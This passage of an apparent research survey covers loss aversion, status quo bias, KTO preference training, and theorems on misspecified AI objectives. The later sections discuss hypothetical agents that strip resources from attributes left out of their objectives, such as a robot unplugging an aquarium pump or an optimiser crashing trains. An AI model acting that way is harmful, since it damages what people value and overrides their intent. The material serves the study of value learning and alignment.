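Most of these tests assumed that everyone is loss averse. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption accounts for much of the confusion. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that people with $\lambda$ below 1, who weigh gains more than losses, respond to a change in expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people. If an experiment mixes the two groups, their responses can cancel out. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 1,524 people in total, and measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing what that person expected.

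In the first study, 500 people in San Diego said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were certain (such as 20 cents a line) and others uncertain (such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents). These two example rates pay the same on average, so a person who offers less work at the uncertain one shows loss aversion.

Next, everyone chose how much to work for an even chance of being paid 20 cents a line. In the other half of cases they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In the "high" version the $20 had a 45% probability and nothing had 5%, and in the "low" version these were swapped. The fixed payments don't depend on work, so in standard economics they shouldn't affect it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model they do, because a person who expects $20 feels worse about earning less from transcription. The model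 values the promise of one more line at

$$0.5 \times 20 \times \big[1 + (p-q)(\lambda-1)\big] \text{ cents},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the $20 and $q$ that of nothing. With $\lambda = 2$ this comes to 14 cents in the high version and 6 in the low one. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it comes to 8 and 12, so a gain-seeking person should work less when she expects more.

People worked about 26% more in the high version, and the increase tended to be larger for those who had been more loss averse in the first stage. The correlation was 0.18, which is reliable in a sample of this size but small.

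The second experiment studied trading among 1,024 people in Bonn. Each person received an object and compared it with another, and those who liked the object they had received unusually strongly were counted as more loss averse. They then received an object from a different pair and could swap it for the other one. In one condition, their choice was final. In the other, there was a 50% chance that the experimenter would swap the object whatever they chose. Trying to keep it then meant facing a coin flip, which loss-averse people dislike, and they could avoid the uncertainty by agreeing to swap. With $\lambda = 2$, the model predicts that a person will try to keep her object only if it is worth at least three times as much to her as the other one.

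The chance of a forced swap made no difference on average, but its effect varied with $\lambda$. In both conditions 38% of people chose to swap, which on its own would have looked like another failure for expectations. In the fitted line, however, the chance of a forced swap lowered the probability of choosing to trade by about 23 percentage points for someone with $\lambda = 0.5$ and raised it by about 21 for someone with $\lambda = 2.5$.

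Together, these results are the best evidence that expectations shift people's reference points, and they give a credible reason why earlier experiments disagreed. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also report results that their model doesn't explain. In the transcription experiment, gain-seeking people should have worked less when they expected more, but on average they worked slightly more. People also responded less to expectations than their measured loss aversion implied. In the trading experiment, the effect should have changed sign at $\lambda = 1$ but did so at about 1.5. When nobody could force a swap, loss-averse people were more reluctant to trade, although loss aversion should have made no difference in the main version of the model. The researchers suggest that the status quo, attention, anchoring on a first impression or limits on reasoning may also influence behavior.

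Another reason for caution is that people's attitudes to gains and losses explained only about 2% of the variation in who traded. The model also breaks down when loss aversion is strong. At $\lambda = 3$, the coin flip for 100 is worth exactly nothing to someone who expects it, and above 3 she would rather get nothing for certain than take the flip. The researchers therefore capped their estimates at 3, and about a fifth of the estimates in the transcription experiment hit the cap.

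The share of gain-seeking people, about a quarter in both experiments, is also approximate. In the transcription experiment, 29% of the individual estimates fell on the gain-seeking side, but only 11% did so by a statistically significant margin, and half of all the estimates were too imprecise to put on either side. Other researchers have still found similar shares among students, and up to 59% in the general population.

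Loss aversion may not be a single trait. The people in San Diego also chose between monetary gambles, and their loss aversion in the gambles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their loss aversion about work. Loss aversion in the gambles also didn't predict how they responded to the change in expectations. So someone who learned a person's $\lambda$ from her bets would know very little about how she treats gains and losses in her job.

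### Staying with the present arrangement

In the experiments so far, the status quo was a possible zero point for measuring monetary gains and losses. It can also be one of the options, and people then choose it more often than its merits seem to warrant. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this the status quo bias in 1988. They described the same options to everyone but told some people that one option was the existing arrangement.

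Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original scenarios with American participants recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. In one scenario, a highway safety commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some participants chose among four splits, such as 70% for cars and 30% for roads. Others read that one of those splits was the current budget and chose whether to keep it. In both rounds, participants were more likely to choose each split when it was the current budget than when it was a change from it, with odds at least 2.4 times as high.

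The bias also appeared when people chose between job offers from colleges and, less strongly, between investments. It was largely absent when they chose the colour of a car they had ordered, although the 1988 study had found it for every colour. Xiao and colleagues point out that a buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and she knows exactly what she will get. Changing jobs means moving house, leaving friends and discovering what the new place is like. If people simply preferred whatever exists, they should have shown the bias when choosing the colour too. The pattern fits better with the explanation that people stay put because change may bring drawbacks nobody has mentioned, though four scenarios that differ in many ways can't prove it.

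Loss aversion is another possible explanation. When two options are about equally good but in different ways, switching from one to the other brings both gains and losses, and people weigh the losses more heavily. This should affect choices about budgets as much as choices about jobs, but matter less for choices about colours, where there is little to lose. People may also fear regretting an action more than a failure to act, or assume that an arrangement is good because it has lasted. The replication did not try to separate these causes.

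Outside the laboratory the effect can be large. Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, the standard policy gave drivers a full right to sue after an accident. They could give up part of that right for a lower premium, but 75% kept all of it. In New Jersey, the standard policy was cheaper and limited the right to sue, and only 20% of drivers paid more for the full right. Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but they are unlikely to differ that much in how they value the right to sue. An observer who inferred drivers' preferences from the policies they chose would reach opposite conclusions in the two states.

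### Guessing at what an option leaves out

The closest human parallel to an unaddressed outcome is an option with missing information. People judging such an option can assume the missing value is average, or they can mark the option down because the value is missing. Suppose two flats are alike except that the first scores 4 out of 10 for quietness and the advertisement for the second doesn't mention noise. A tenant who assumes the second flat scores an average 5 will choose it, while one who treats the omission as a bad sign and assumes 2 will choose the first.

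In an early version of their mug experiment, Ericson and Fuster unintentionally led people to fill a gap of this kind. They told 63 people that they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap their mug, but not that the chances had been assigned at random. The results were the reverse of those with the visible coin. Only 38% of the people with a 10% chance wanted to keep the mug, against 71% of those with a 90% chance. Heffetz reports Ericson and Fuster's explanation that people did not know what the mug was worth, so they took a low chance of swapping it as a clue that it was probably worse than the alternative.

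On this reading, people raised or lowered their guess about the mug according to what they thought the experimenter's rule implied, rather than assuming it was average or automatically marking it down. When a visible coin toss removed that clue, the pattern reversed. However, both versions of the experiment were small, and nobody asked the participants what they believed about the mug.

Similarly, the job scenario in the status quo experiments doesn't describe the colleagues at any of the colleges, including the participant's supposed current one. If participants assumed the same average colleagues everywhere, colleagues wouldn't affect their choice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have felt that they knew their present workplace, as they would in life, and treated only the other colleges as unknown. That would amount to rating the unfamiliar options lower. Samuelson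 and Zeckhauser doubted that people filling in a questionnaire would imagine so much. Even if they did, the scenario can't show how much lower they rated those options, because they could also have imagined the cost of moving.

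## Should a value learner copy people's reference points?

People's choices depend on their reference points. A value learner that studies those choices could copy the reference points and weigh a person's losses as heavily as she does, or it could treat the reference points as a distortion and try to work out what she would want without them.

The case for copying people's reference points is that falling short of them hurts. Suppose a robot gives a room a quick clean when its owner expected a thorough one. Apart from any disappointment, the quick clean is worth 6 to her and the thorough one 10. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with $\eta = 1$ and losses counting double, her disappointment subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 points, leaving her at −2. If she had expected a quick clean, she would be at 6. A robot that ignored her expectations would score the quick clean at 6 in both cases. Bostrom and Ord (2006)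 accept in *The Reversal Test* that emotional reactions are among the consequences of a choice. They also cite evidence that people overestimate how long such reactions last, so a learner that copied the owner's forecast of her disappointment would probably give it too much weight.

The case against copying people's reference points is that rewording a question can move them. Bostrom and Ord describe a 1981 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman offered people two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. Only 22%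 of them chose the certain programme, although the outcomes were identical. A learner that copied these answers would recommend different programmes depending on how its designers worded the question. Disappointment can't justify the switch, because the same number of people live and die under both wordings.

The two arguments concern different parts of Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, the outcome's own value and the gain or loss a person feels by comparison. Baillon and colleagues report that the decision theorists Köbberling and Wakker interpret the outcome's own value as the normative part, the one that should guide a choice.

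The first part is also the better one to extend to outcomes the data never addresses. If a new outcome shares features with familiar ones, the learner can use those features to estimate what it is worth. The feeling of gain or loss depends on that estimate and on what the person had or expected, and she may have no particular expectation about an outcome she has never imagined. Her sensitivity to losses may not carry over either, since it can differ between money and work. The learner can still predict her disappointment and count it as a consequence, without adopting her reference point as its own zero point. If the robot unplugs the aquarium pump, the fish die even if the owner never finds out and feels no loss.

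In practice, attachment is hard to separate from error. Bostrom and Ord point out that someone who refuses to swap a mug may have grown attached to it, in which case keeping it is no mistake. A learner that sees only her refusal can't tell which of the two explains it.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to detect status quo bias, which they define as irrational. Suppose someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it. Most quantities can take many values, and few of those are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. She therefore needs a reason to think it is, and if she has none, bias is the likely explanation.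 Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people would object to either raising or lowering.

A robot with the status quo default will neither raise nor lower anything its data doesn't mention, whether or not there is reason to think the current level is a good one. If the owner chose to keep the aquarium at 24°C, there is good reason to think that temperature is close to the best one. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar defence of the ratio of heart size to body size, which evolution has tuned. But the amount of daylight reaching the tank may depend on where a previous tenant hung the curtains, and nobody chose it with fish in mind.

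One reply in defense of the default is that change is itself disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. They caution that people easily overstate this disruption, which happens once, while the benefits can last.

The reply from risk is more useful to a value learner, because it doesn't require the present state to be the best. Suppose the robot knows the tank is either a degree too warm or a degree too cold, but has no idea which. Correcting the temperature would gain 2 points and moving it the wrong way would lose 10. Either change is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 on average, so the robot should leave the heater alone even though it knows 24°C is wrong. The reply works only because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty by itself favours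 neither changing things nor leaving them alone, since unexpected results can be good as well as bad.

A promise gives a different kind of reason to leave things as they are. Bostrom and Ord apply their reversal test only to consequences, and they leave open that there are moral constraints on how people bring those consequences about. If the manufacturer promised the owner that the robot would touch nothing she hadn't mentioned, any change to the tank would break that promise, even an improvement.

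Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for transition costs and risk. In the test's scenario, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it with a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and it seems clear that they should. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to add new poison to prevent this. If the rise is welcome then, it is hard to see why the same rise would have been bad without the poison.

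Both versions of the status quo default go wrong in this story if the agent's data contains nothing about intelligence. An agent that preserves the present state would give the therapy, but would later poison the water to stop intelligence from rising. An agent that compares everything with what would happen if it did nothing would leave the water alone, but would also withhold the therapy. Any realistic preference data would contain something about brain damage, but the agent would make the same mistakes on a subject the data didn't cover, and nothing would correct it.

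Bostrom and Ord's reversal test has limits as a criticism of defaults. It needs a quantity that can go up or down, and unplugging a pump has no obvious opposite. They also note that the test is less conclusive for large changes. Finally, it is aimed at people who judge that a change would be bad, whereas a robot can follow a default because it has no judgement about the change.

### Inferring value from prices

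Suppose a woman asks $7 for a mug that she would have paid at most $3.50 to buy. A learner that ignores reference points will infer that the mug is worth $7 to her if it observes only her asking price, and $3.50 if it observes only her buying price. If it observes both, it has to attribute the difference to random error and settle on a value in between.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the usual explanation. If the mug is worth $G$ to her and she counts whatever she gives up as a loss, then for small sums

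$$\text{asking price} = \lambda G, \qquad \text{buying price} = \frac{G}{\lambda}.$$

Multiplying the two prices gives $G^2 = 24.5$, so the mug is worth about $4.95. Dividing them gives $\lambda^2 = 2$, so $\lambda$ is about 1.41. If instead she doesn't feel the money she spends as a loss, her buying price is the mug's value, $3.50, and $\lambda$ is 2.

Now take a bowl she has never bought or sold. Suppose the learner knows from the bowl's features that she values it twice as much as the mug.

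| How the learner reads the mug prices | Bowl's own value | Most she would pay | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asking price is the value | $14 | $14 | $14 |
| The buying price is the value | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| She feels giving up either the mug or money as a loss | $9.90 | $7 | $14 |
| She feels only giving up the mug as a loss | $7 | $7 | $14 |

If a shop sells the bowl for $10, a robot that trusts her asking price will buy it for her, although she would not have paid more than $7. The two readings that use loss aversion predict the same prices, so no record of her buying and selling could tell them apart. But if the bowl costs $8, a robot that goes by the bowl's own value should buy it under the first reading and not under the second. The learner could find out which reading is right by letting her choose between the mug and some cash as a gift, so that she has nothing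 to lose. She would start to prefer the cash at $4.95 under the first reading and at $3.50 under the second.

The gap between her prices may come entirely from uncertainty about what the mug is worth to her, rather than from loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues discuss a theory called Cautious Utility, in which people who are unsure of a thing's value refuse to sell below the top of their range and refuse to pay above the bottom. The woman's range for the mug would be $3.50 to $7. For an unfamiliar bowl it might be $2 to $20, which makes her asking price ten times her buying price. Loss aversion with a constant $\lambda$ predicts that her asking price will be double her buying price for every object. If Cautious Utility is right, a correction that works for familiar objects could fail badly for outcomes the data never addressed.

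To correct someone's prices for loss aversion, a learner needs her $\lambda$, which it might try to estimate from how she gambles. Chapman and colleagues tested whether loss aversion in people's prices is related to how they gamble, using surveys of 4,000 American adults with real money at stake. They used lottery tickets instead of mugs so that every gain and loss was in the same currency. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. But 58% of people asked for more than they would pay, and 30% asked for less.

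None of the three measures of loss aversion predicted a larger gap between what people would ask and what they would pay, and one was associated with a smaller gap. Noisy answers are an unlikely explanation, since people answered similar questions consistently and the result held after correcting for measurement error. The two prices were also almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), so what someone would pay is a very poor predictor of what she would ask.

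Other studies have found conflicting results. Dean and Ortoleva found a positive link among students at Brown University, and Chapman and colleagues saw hints of one among students and people with very high scores on a cognitive test. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found one in Germany using a physical object and participants who were not students, so their result is harder to attribute to an unusual sample. But Fehr and Kübler found no link in a representative German sample. On this evidence, a learner can't assume that it can use someone's gambles to work out how to correct her prices.

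The wrong correction can be worse than none. Suppose a man's gambles suggest that $\lambda$ is 2, but he would buy or sell the mug at the same price of $5. A learner that corrects his asking price will halve it to $2.50, and one that corrects his buying price will double it to $10.

### A training method with a reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) builds a reference point into the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for feedback on single answers, such as a thumbs-up. The method compares the model in training with a reference policy, usually the version of the model from which training started. The implied reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

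$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference policy give that answer. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over all the answers the current model might give, a quantity known as the KL divergence. Each labelled answer then has the value

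$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off.

Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to give a praised answer, so that $r$ is about 3. If $z_0$ is 1, the loss is $1 - \sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start. If the model has drifted enough overall that $z_0$ is also 3, the loss is back at 0.5. The loss therefore falls below its starting value only if the model's shift towards praised answers is larger than its overall drift.

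Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, because the model would have to generate many new answers. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but suggest that people's reference points are also biased, towards answers they have recently rated.

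KTO uses the form of prospect theory without copying anyone's reference point. Its own reference point, $z_0$, depends only on the model's probabilities, and nobody measures what users expected. Desirable and undesirable answers have equal weights by default, so the method is loss averse only if a designer changes them. After adjusting for the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers equal or slightly more weight, though they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also consider it almost certain that people judge text differently from monetary gambles. The reference point also doesn't act as a default value for outcomes the data never addresses. An answer that nobody labelled has no term of its own in the loss, and its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other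 answers.

One of their theorems shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between the answers, but changes the gains and losses if the reference point stays fixed. Comparisons alone therefore can't reveal how far above or below a person's reference point an answer feels to them.

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison it scored 53.5% on a set of school maths problems, against 40.0% for DPO. Without $z_0$ it scored 49.5%, so the reference point helped, but most of the advantage over DPO remained. Replacing the curved value function with a straight line had a larger effect, lowering the score to 42.0%.

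Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained models with DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, under identical conditions and found none of the alternatives significantly better. On maths problems, KTO was about 2 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and almost 4 points behind at 7 billion. In *Bathys* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, KTO raised accuracy by 3.5 points on a smaller model and 1.5 on a larger one, while DPO lowered it on both. The test had only 200 questions, so the larger model's gain was three more correct answers. Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also doesn't require prospect theory. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a method that instead trains the model as a classifier of good and bad answers.

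Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found in *Humanline* that updating the reference policy during training can help. They repeatedly replaced it with a slightly earlier version of the model being trained, and limited the influence of any single word. With these changes, KTO and two other methods did as well when trained on a fixed set of answers as they did with fresh answers generated during training. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, although updating it at every step made training collapse on maths problems. Liu and colleagues justify the design by prospect theory, but admit that the theory is not guaranteed to apply to generated text.

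*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* is the work closest to the problem of unaddressed outcomes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them in another, such as training on engineering questions and testing on cooking questions. They compared KTO with four other preference-training methods and found that the choice of method often mattered less than how they adapted the model to the new domain. Having a larger model write answers for the new domain, then training on those as the preferred answers, helped most. This greatly reduced the drop in performance but also made the models' answers much less varied.

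## What happens if silence is read as indifference?

The neutral default requires no effort from a designer, who writes down what she can measure and leaves everything else with a weight of zero. This default led the cleaning robot to unplug the aquarium pump for two extra points of tidiness, but only because the plug was in the way. An agent with limited resources has a reason to do such harm even when nothing is in its way, because it can take resources from what its objective omits and use them for what its objective includes.

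### The omitted-attributes theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an agent whose objective, the proxy, includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. The person's true utility $U$ rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the rest. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, determines which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. No attribute $i$ can fall below its floor $b_i$. The agent changes the world gradually and raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

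Suppose a household robot has 10 hours a week to divide between tidying ($a$) and looking after the aquarium ($b$). The owner's true utility is $\ln a + \ln b$, so an extra hour matters most for the task that has fewer hours. An even split gives a utility of $\ln 5 + \ln 5 = 3.22$. A robot told only about tidying will give the aquarium as little time as it can. If the minimum is 0.01 hours, utility is $\ln 9.99 + \ln 0.01 = -2.30$. If the minimum is 0.0001 hours, utility is −6.91, and it falls without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

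If the agent ever settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. The result can still be tolerable. If the fish always get at least one hour, the agent's final split is worth 2.20, which is less than an even split is worth.

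The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worth less than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every $u$ and every proxy that omits something, a low enough floor on any single omitted attribute leads the agent to eventually drive true utility down to $u$ or below.

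To see why, set $u$ to 0 in the robot example. The owner then tolerates any split with $ab \ge 1$. Compactness guarantees that one of these splits has the most tidying, and here it is $a = 9.90$ and $b = 0.10$. If the floor allows it, the agent can take a little more time from the fish and push $a$ above 9.90. No tolerable split has that much tidying, so the new split is worth less than 0. The same argument works for $u = -10$ or $u = -1{,}000$, provided the floor is low enough.

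The compactness condition matters because some omissions are harmless. If the owner's utility were $a + b$, an agent that moved every hour to tidying would leave her no worse off, since the total would still be 10. The harm comes from diminishing returns, or from attributes needing more resources per unit as they grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the ratio of an attribute's marginal value to its marginal cost its sensitivity, and show that the condition holds if, among other things, every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Most things people want have this property, at least roughly.

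A designer may not notice the problem at first. In one of the paper's examples, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. As the system shifts resources towards the two in its objective, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5, and a test that ended then would show an improvement. The total then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 and the other two at 0.

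Reading silence as indifference can work for a while. Suppose a robot spends one hour tidying and nine looking after its owner's fish. If it is told only about tidying, it will move hours from the fish to tidying. This helps the owner until the split is even, and she remains better off than at the start until the robot spends nine hours tidying and one on the fish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small increases in the proxy also increase true utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity and the agent wastes nothing. The person has to change the proxy or stop the agent before it goes too far. If the agent might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

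The philosopher Neth has objected that the model considers only proxies that omit an attribute, whereas a designer might include every attribute in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this objection and then find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it does not show that all such proxies are catastrophic. But it means that listing everything people care about would not by itself make an objective safe.

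Cross and colleagues also give an example of how much damage a single wrong value can do. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An objective that copies the first three values but gives the crash a 1 will lead a strong optimiser to crash the trains. With a default of 0.5 for the crash, the agent would instead let both trains go straight on, which scores 0.9. A mistaken default for a whole outcome is harmless as long as the agent can reach an outcome it scores higher. But an agent with many unaddressed outcomes to choose from has many chances to find one whose default is too high.

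### Is an arbitrary new state as good as the present one?

"Neutral" can also mean scoring an unaddressed outcome as equal to the present state, on the assumption that an unknown change is as likely to help as to harm. This reasoning resembles Bostrom and Ord's argument about uncertainty. The score would be reasonable if the present state were typical, but people have spent a long time improving the world, so a state chosen without regard to what they want will probably be much worse.

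Marklund and colleagues turn this observation into a definition of catastrophe with two reference values. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the value expected if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value expected from a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, those events are statistically independent of the designer's reward function, and their probability distribution has the shortest possible description as a computer program. An agent's expected performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

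$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 0$, this covers any performance no better than having no agent. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has eliminated the whole advantage of the present course of events over an unrelated one. In the grid example from the opening section, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3 has destroyed about 62% of that advantage. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that advantage.

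Marklund and colleagues set the lower reference value above the worst possible result because they want it to describe harm done as a by-product. People who clear a rainforest for reasons unrelated to its animals do those animals great harm, but much less than if they set out to torture them.

An agent that scores a new state as equal to the present one ignores this drop. Suppose an agent in the grid could scramble the world's state at every step, and its objective gave it a bonus of 0.1 for doing so. If it considered a scrambled world no worse than an unscrambled one, it would take the bonus, and the designer would lose 7.8 in expectation.

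A move across a grid would not ordinarily be called a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also apply the definition to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. They imagine a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block, where a human player has spent a long time building a city. A program that filled every cell at random would almost certainly leave no fine buildings or parks, and an empty world would have none either. The random rule takes only 12 characters of Python, excluding the code that every such program shares. A rule that reliably produced a good city would have to describe one, which would surely take more. By the same reasoning, such a short rule would be very unlikely to produce the city that the designer most detests, such as one full of spider-shaped buildings, but losing the existing city would still be a catastrophe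 to the person who built it.

The Minecraft argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though they consider such languages pathological. They also accept that the definition fails if people have made the world worse than an unrelated one, because the baseline would then be below the orthogonal value. Neither exception looks important in practice.

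The argument also applies to parts of the world that nobody has deliberately improved. Nobody chose the level of oxygen in the air, for example, but people need it. Humans evolved on a planet that already had oxygen, so their needs match their surroundings. An agent therefore can't assume that a feature is unimportant just because no person put it there.

This is consistent with the reversal test, which is a way of questioning whether the present state is better than the states right next to it. A state can be far better than a random one and still have room for improvement nearby. In the grid, the reward is 0.49 at a point six squares from the desired square and far from the one to avoid. One step in a random direction leaves the reward at about 0.49 on average, because the step is about as likely to lead closer as further away. A jump to a random square lowers the average to about 0. Scoring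 an unaddressed change as neutral is therefore a fair estimate if the change is small and undirected, but a very optimistic one if it rearranges a large part of the world.

Usually, only a capable agent can make changes of the second kind. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent choosing random actions in Minecraft would hardly affect the city. Turning the whole world into something unrelated to what people want would take skill.

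### How much must a fixed objective contain?

If a capable agent can reach a huge number of outcomes, its designer might try to write an objective in advance that ranks them well enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) calculate how much information about the designer's preferences such an objective would need. They assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the objective scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Their result applies however the designer fills the gaps in the objective, including with the neutral default.

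In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction $p$ of them are safe. The agent can reach any particular outcome with probability $q$. The agent knows which outcomes it can reach, but the designer doesn't. It then picks the reachable outcome that its objective scores highest. For that outcome to be safe with probability at least $V$, where $V$ is greater than $p$, the objective must contain at least

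$$\frac{1}{q}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets is roughly the cost of identifying one safe outcome. The factor $1/q$ is there because any given outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to identify many alternatives. The general theorem has the same form. It replaces $V$ with a safety threshold, $q$ with the reachability of the most reachable outcome, and $p$ with a figure for how well an agent does when it skilfully pursues an objective unrelated to human preferences.

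Suppose $V$ is 50%, $p$ is 1% and $q$ is one in a million. The bracket comes to 2.33, so the objective needs about 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. If only one outcome in $2^{1000}$ were safe, she would need about 500 million. The paper's own example, a coding agent, is more extreme. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. Whether a designer could collect enough comparisons for a safe objective depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

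The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A learner could not infer from the badness of killing one fish that killing two is bad. Real value learners generalise through features, so this assumption makes the task look much harder than it is. To address this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same value. They argue that clustering hardly helps, because similar outcomes will tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

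The result depends heavily on that argument. Suppose each cluster contains a million outcomes. If all or none of them are reachable, the designer still needs 2.3 million bits. If each is reachable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that the agent can reach at least one, and the theorem requires fewer than 4 bits. Real clusters are presumably somewhere in between, but the gap is too wide for the formula to give even a rough estimate. The second version also rules out any relationship between clusters, whereas a weighted sum of features connects all of them.

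The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are reachable. This fits poorly with the idea that people have already improved the world. For example, they have built hospitals because they want them, which makes outcomes with hospitals easier to reach. The theorem also treats outcomes as unrelated, so it cannot represent a rule that favours outcomes resembling the present one. A designer might use such a rule to try to keep an agent safe without describing everything she values.

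The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and optimises its objective perfectly. Marklund and colleagues show that a weaker agent can be useful. Under their Goldilocks' Law, however little information the designer provides, some objective combined with some limit on optimisation produces a better result than the best policy chosen without any information. The law assumes only that the policies that look best in advance don't all turn out equally well. It guarantees that a suitable limit exists but doesn't help the designer find it. Developers already impose limits of this kind when they stop training early or penalise a language model for straying from an earlier version of itself.

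The March paper measures catastrophe against an agent that skilfully pursues an unrelated objective. Marklund and colleagues later dropped this reference value in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to do in the environment, which is far from obvious. They also state that the March results don't settle whether a trained model with frozen parameters is safe, or whether an objective that people keep updating would avoid catastrophe. The March paper makes a good case that strong optimisation of a sparse, fixed objective is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the systems now in use work this way.

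### When scoring the unknown as zero works

Experiments in offline reinforcement learning seem to suggest the opposite. In this setting, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. Logs are easy to collect, but someone has to label each step with a reward, so most of the log may have no labels. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero and trained the agent as if those labels were correct.

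The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the skill of the agent that produced the data, and a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero for the rest | True rewards for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
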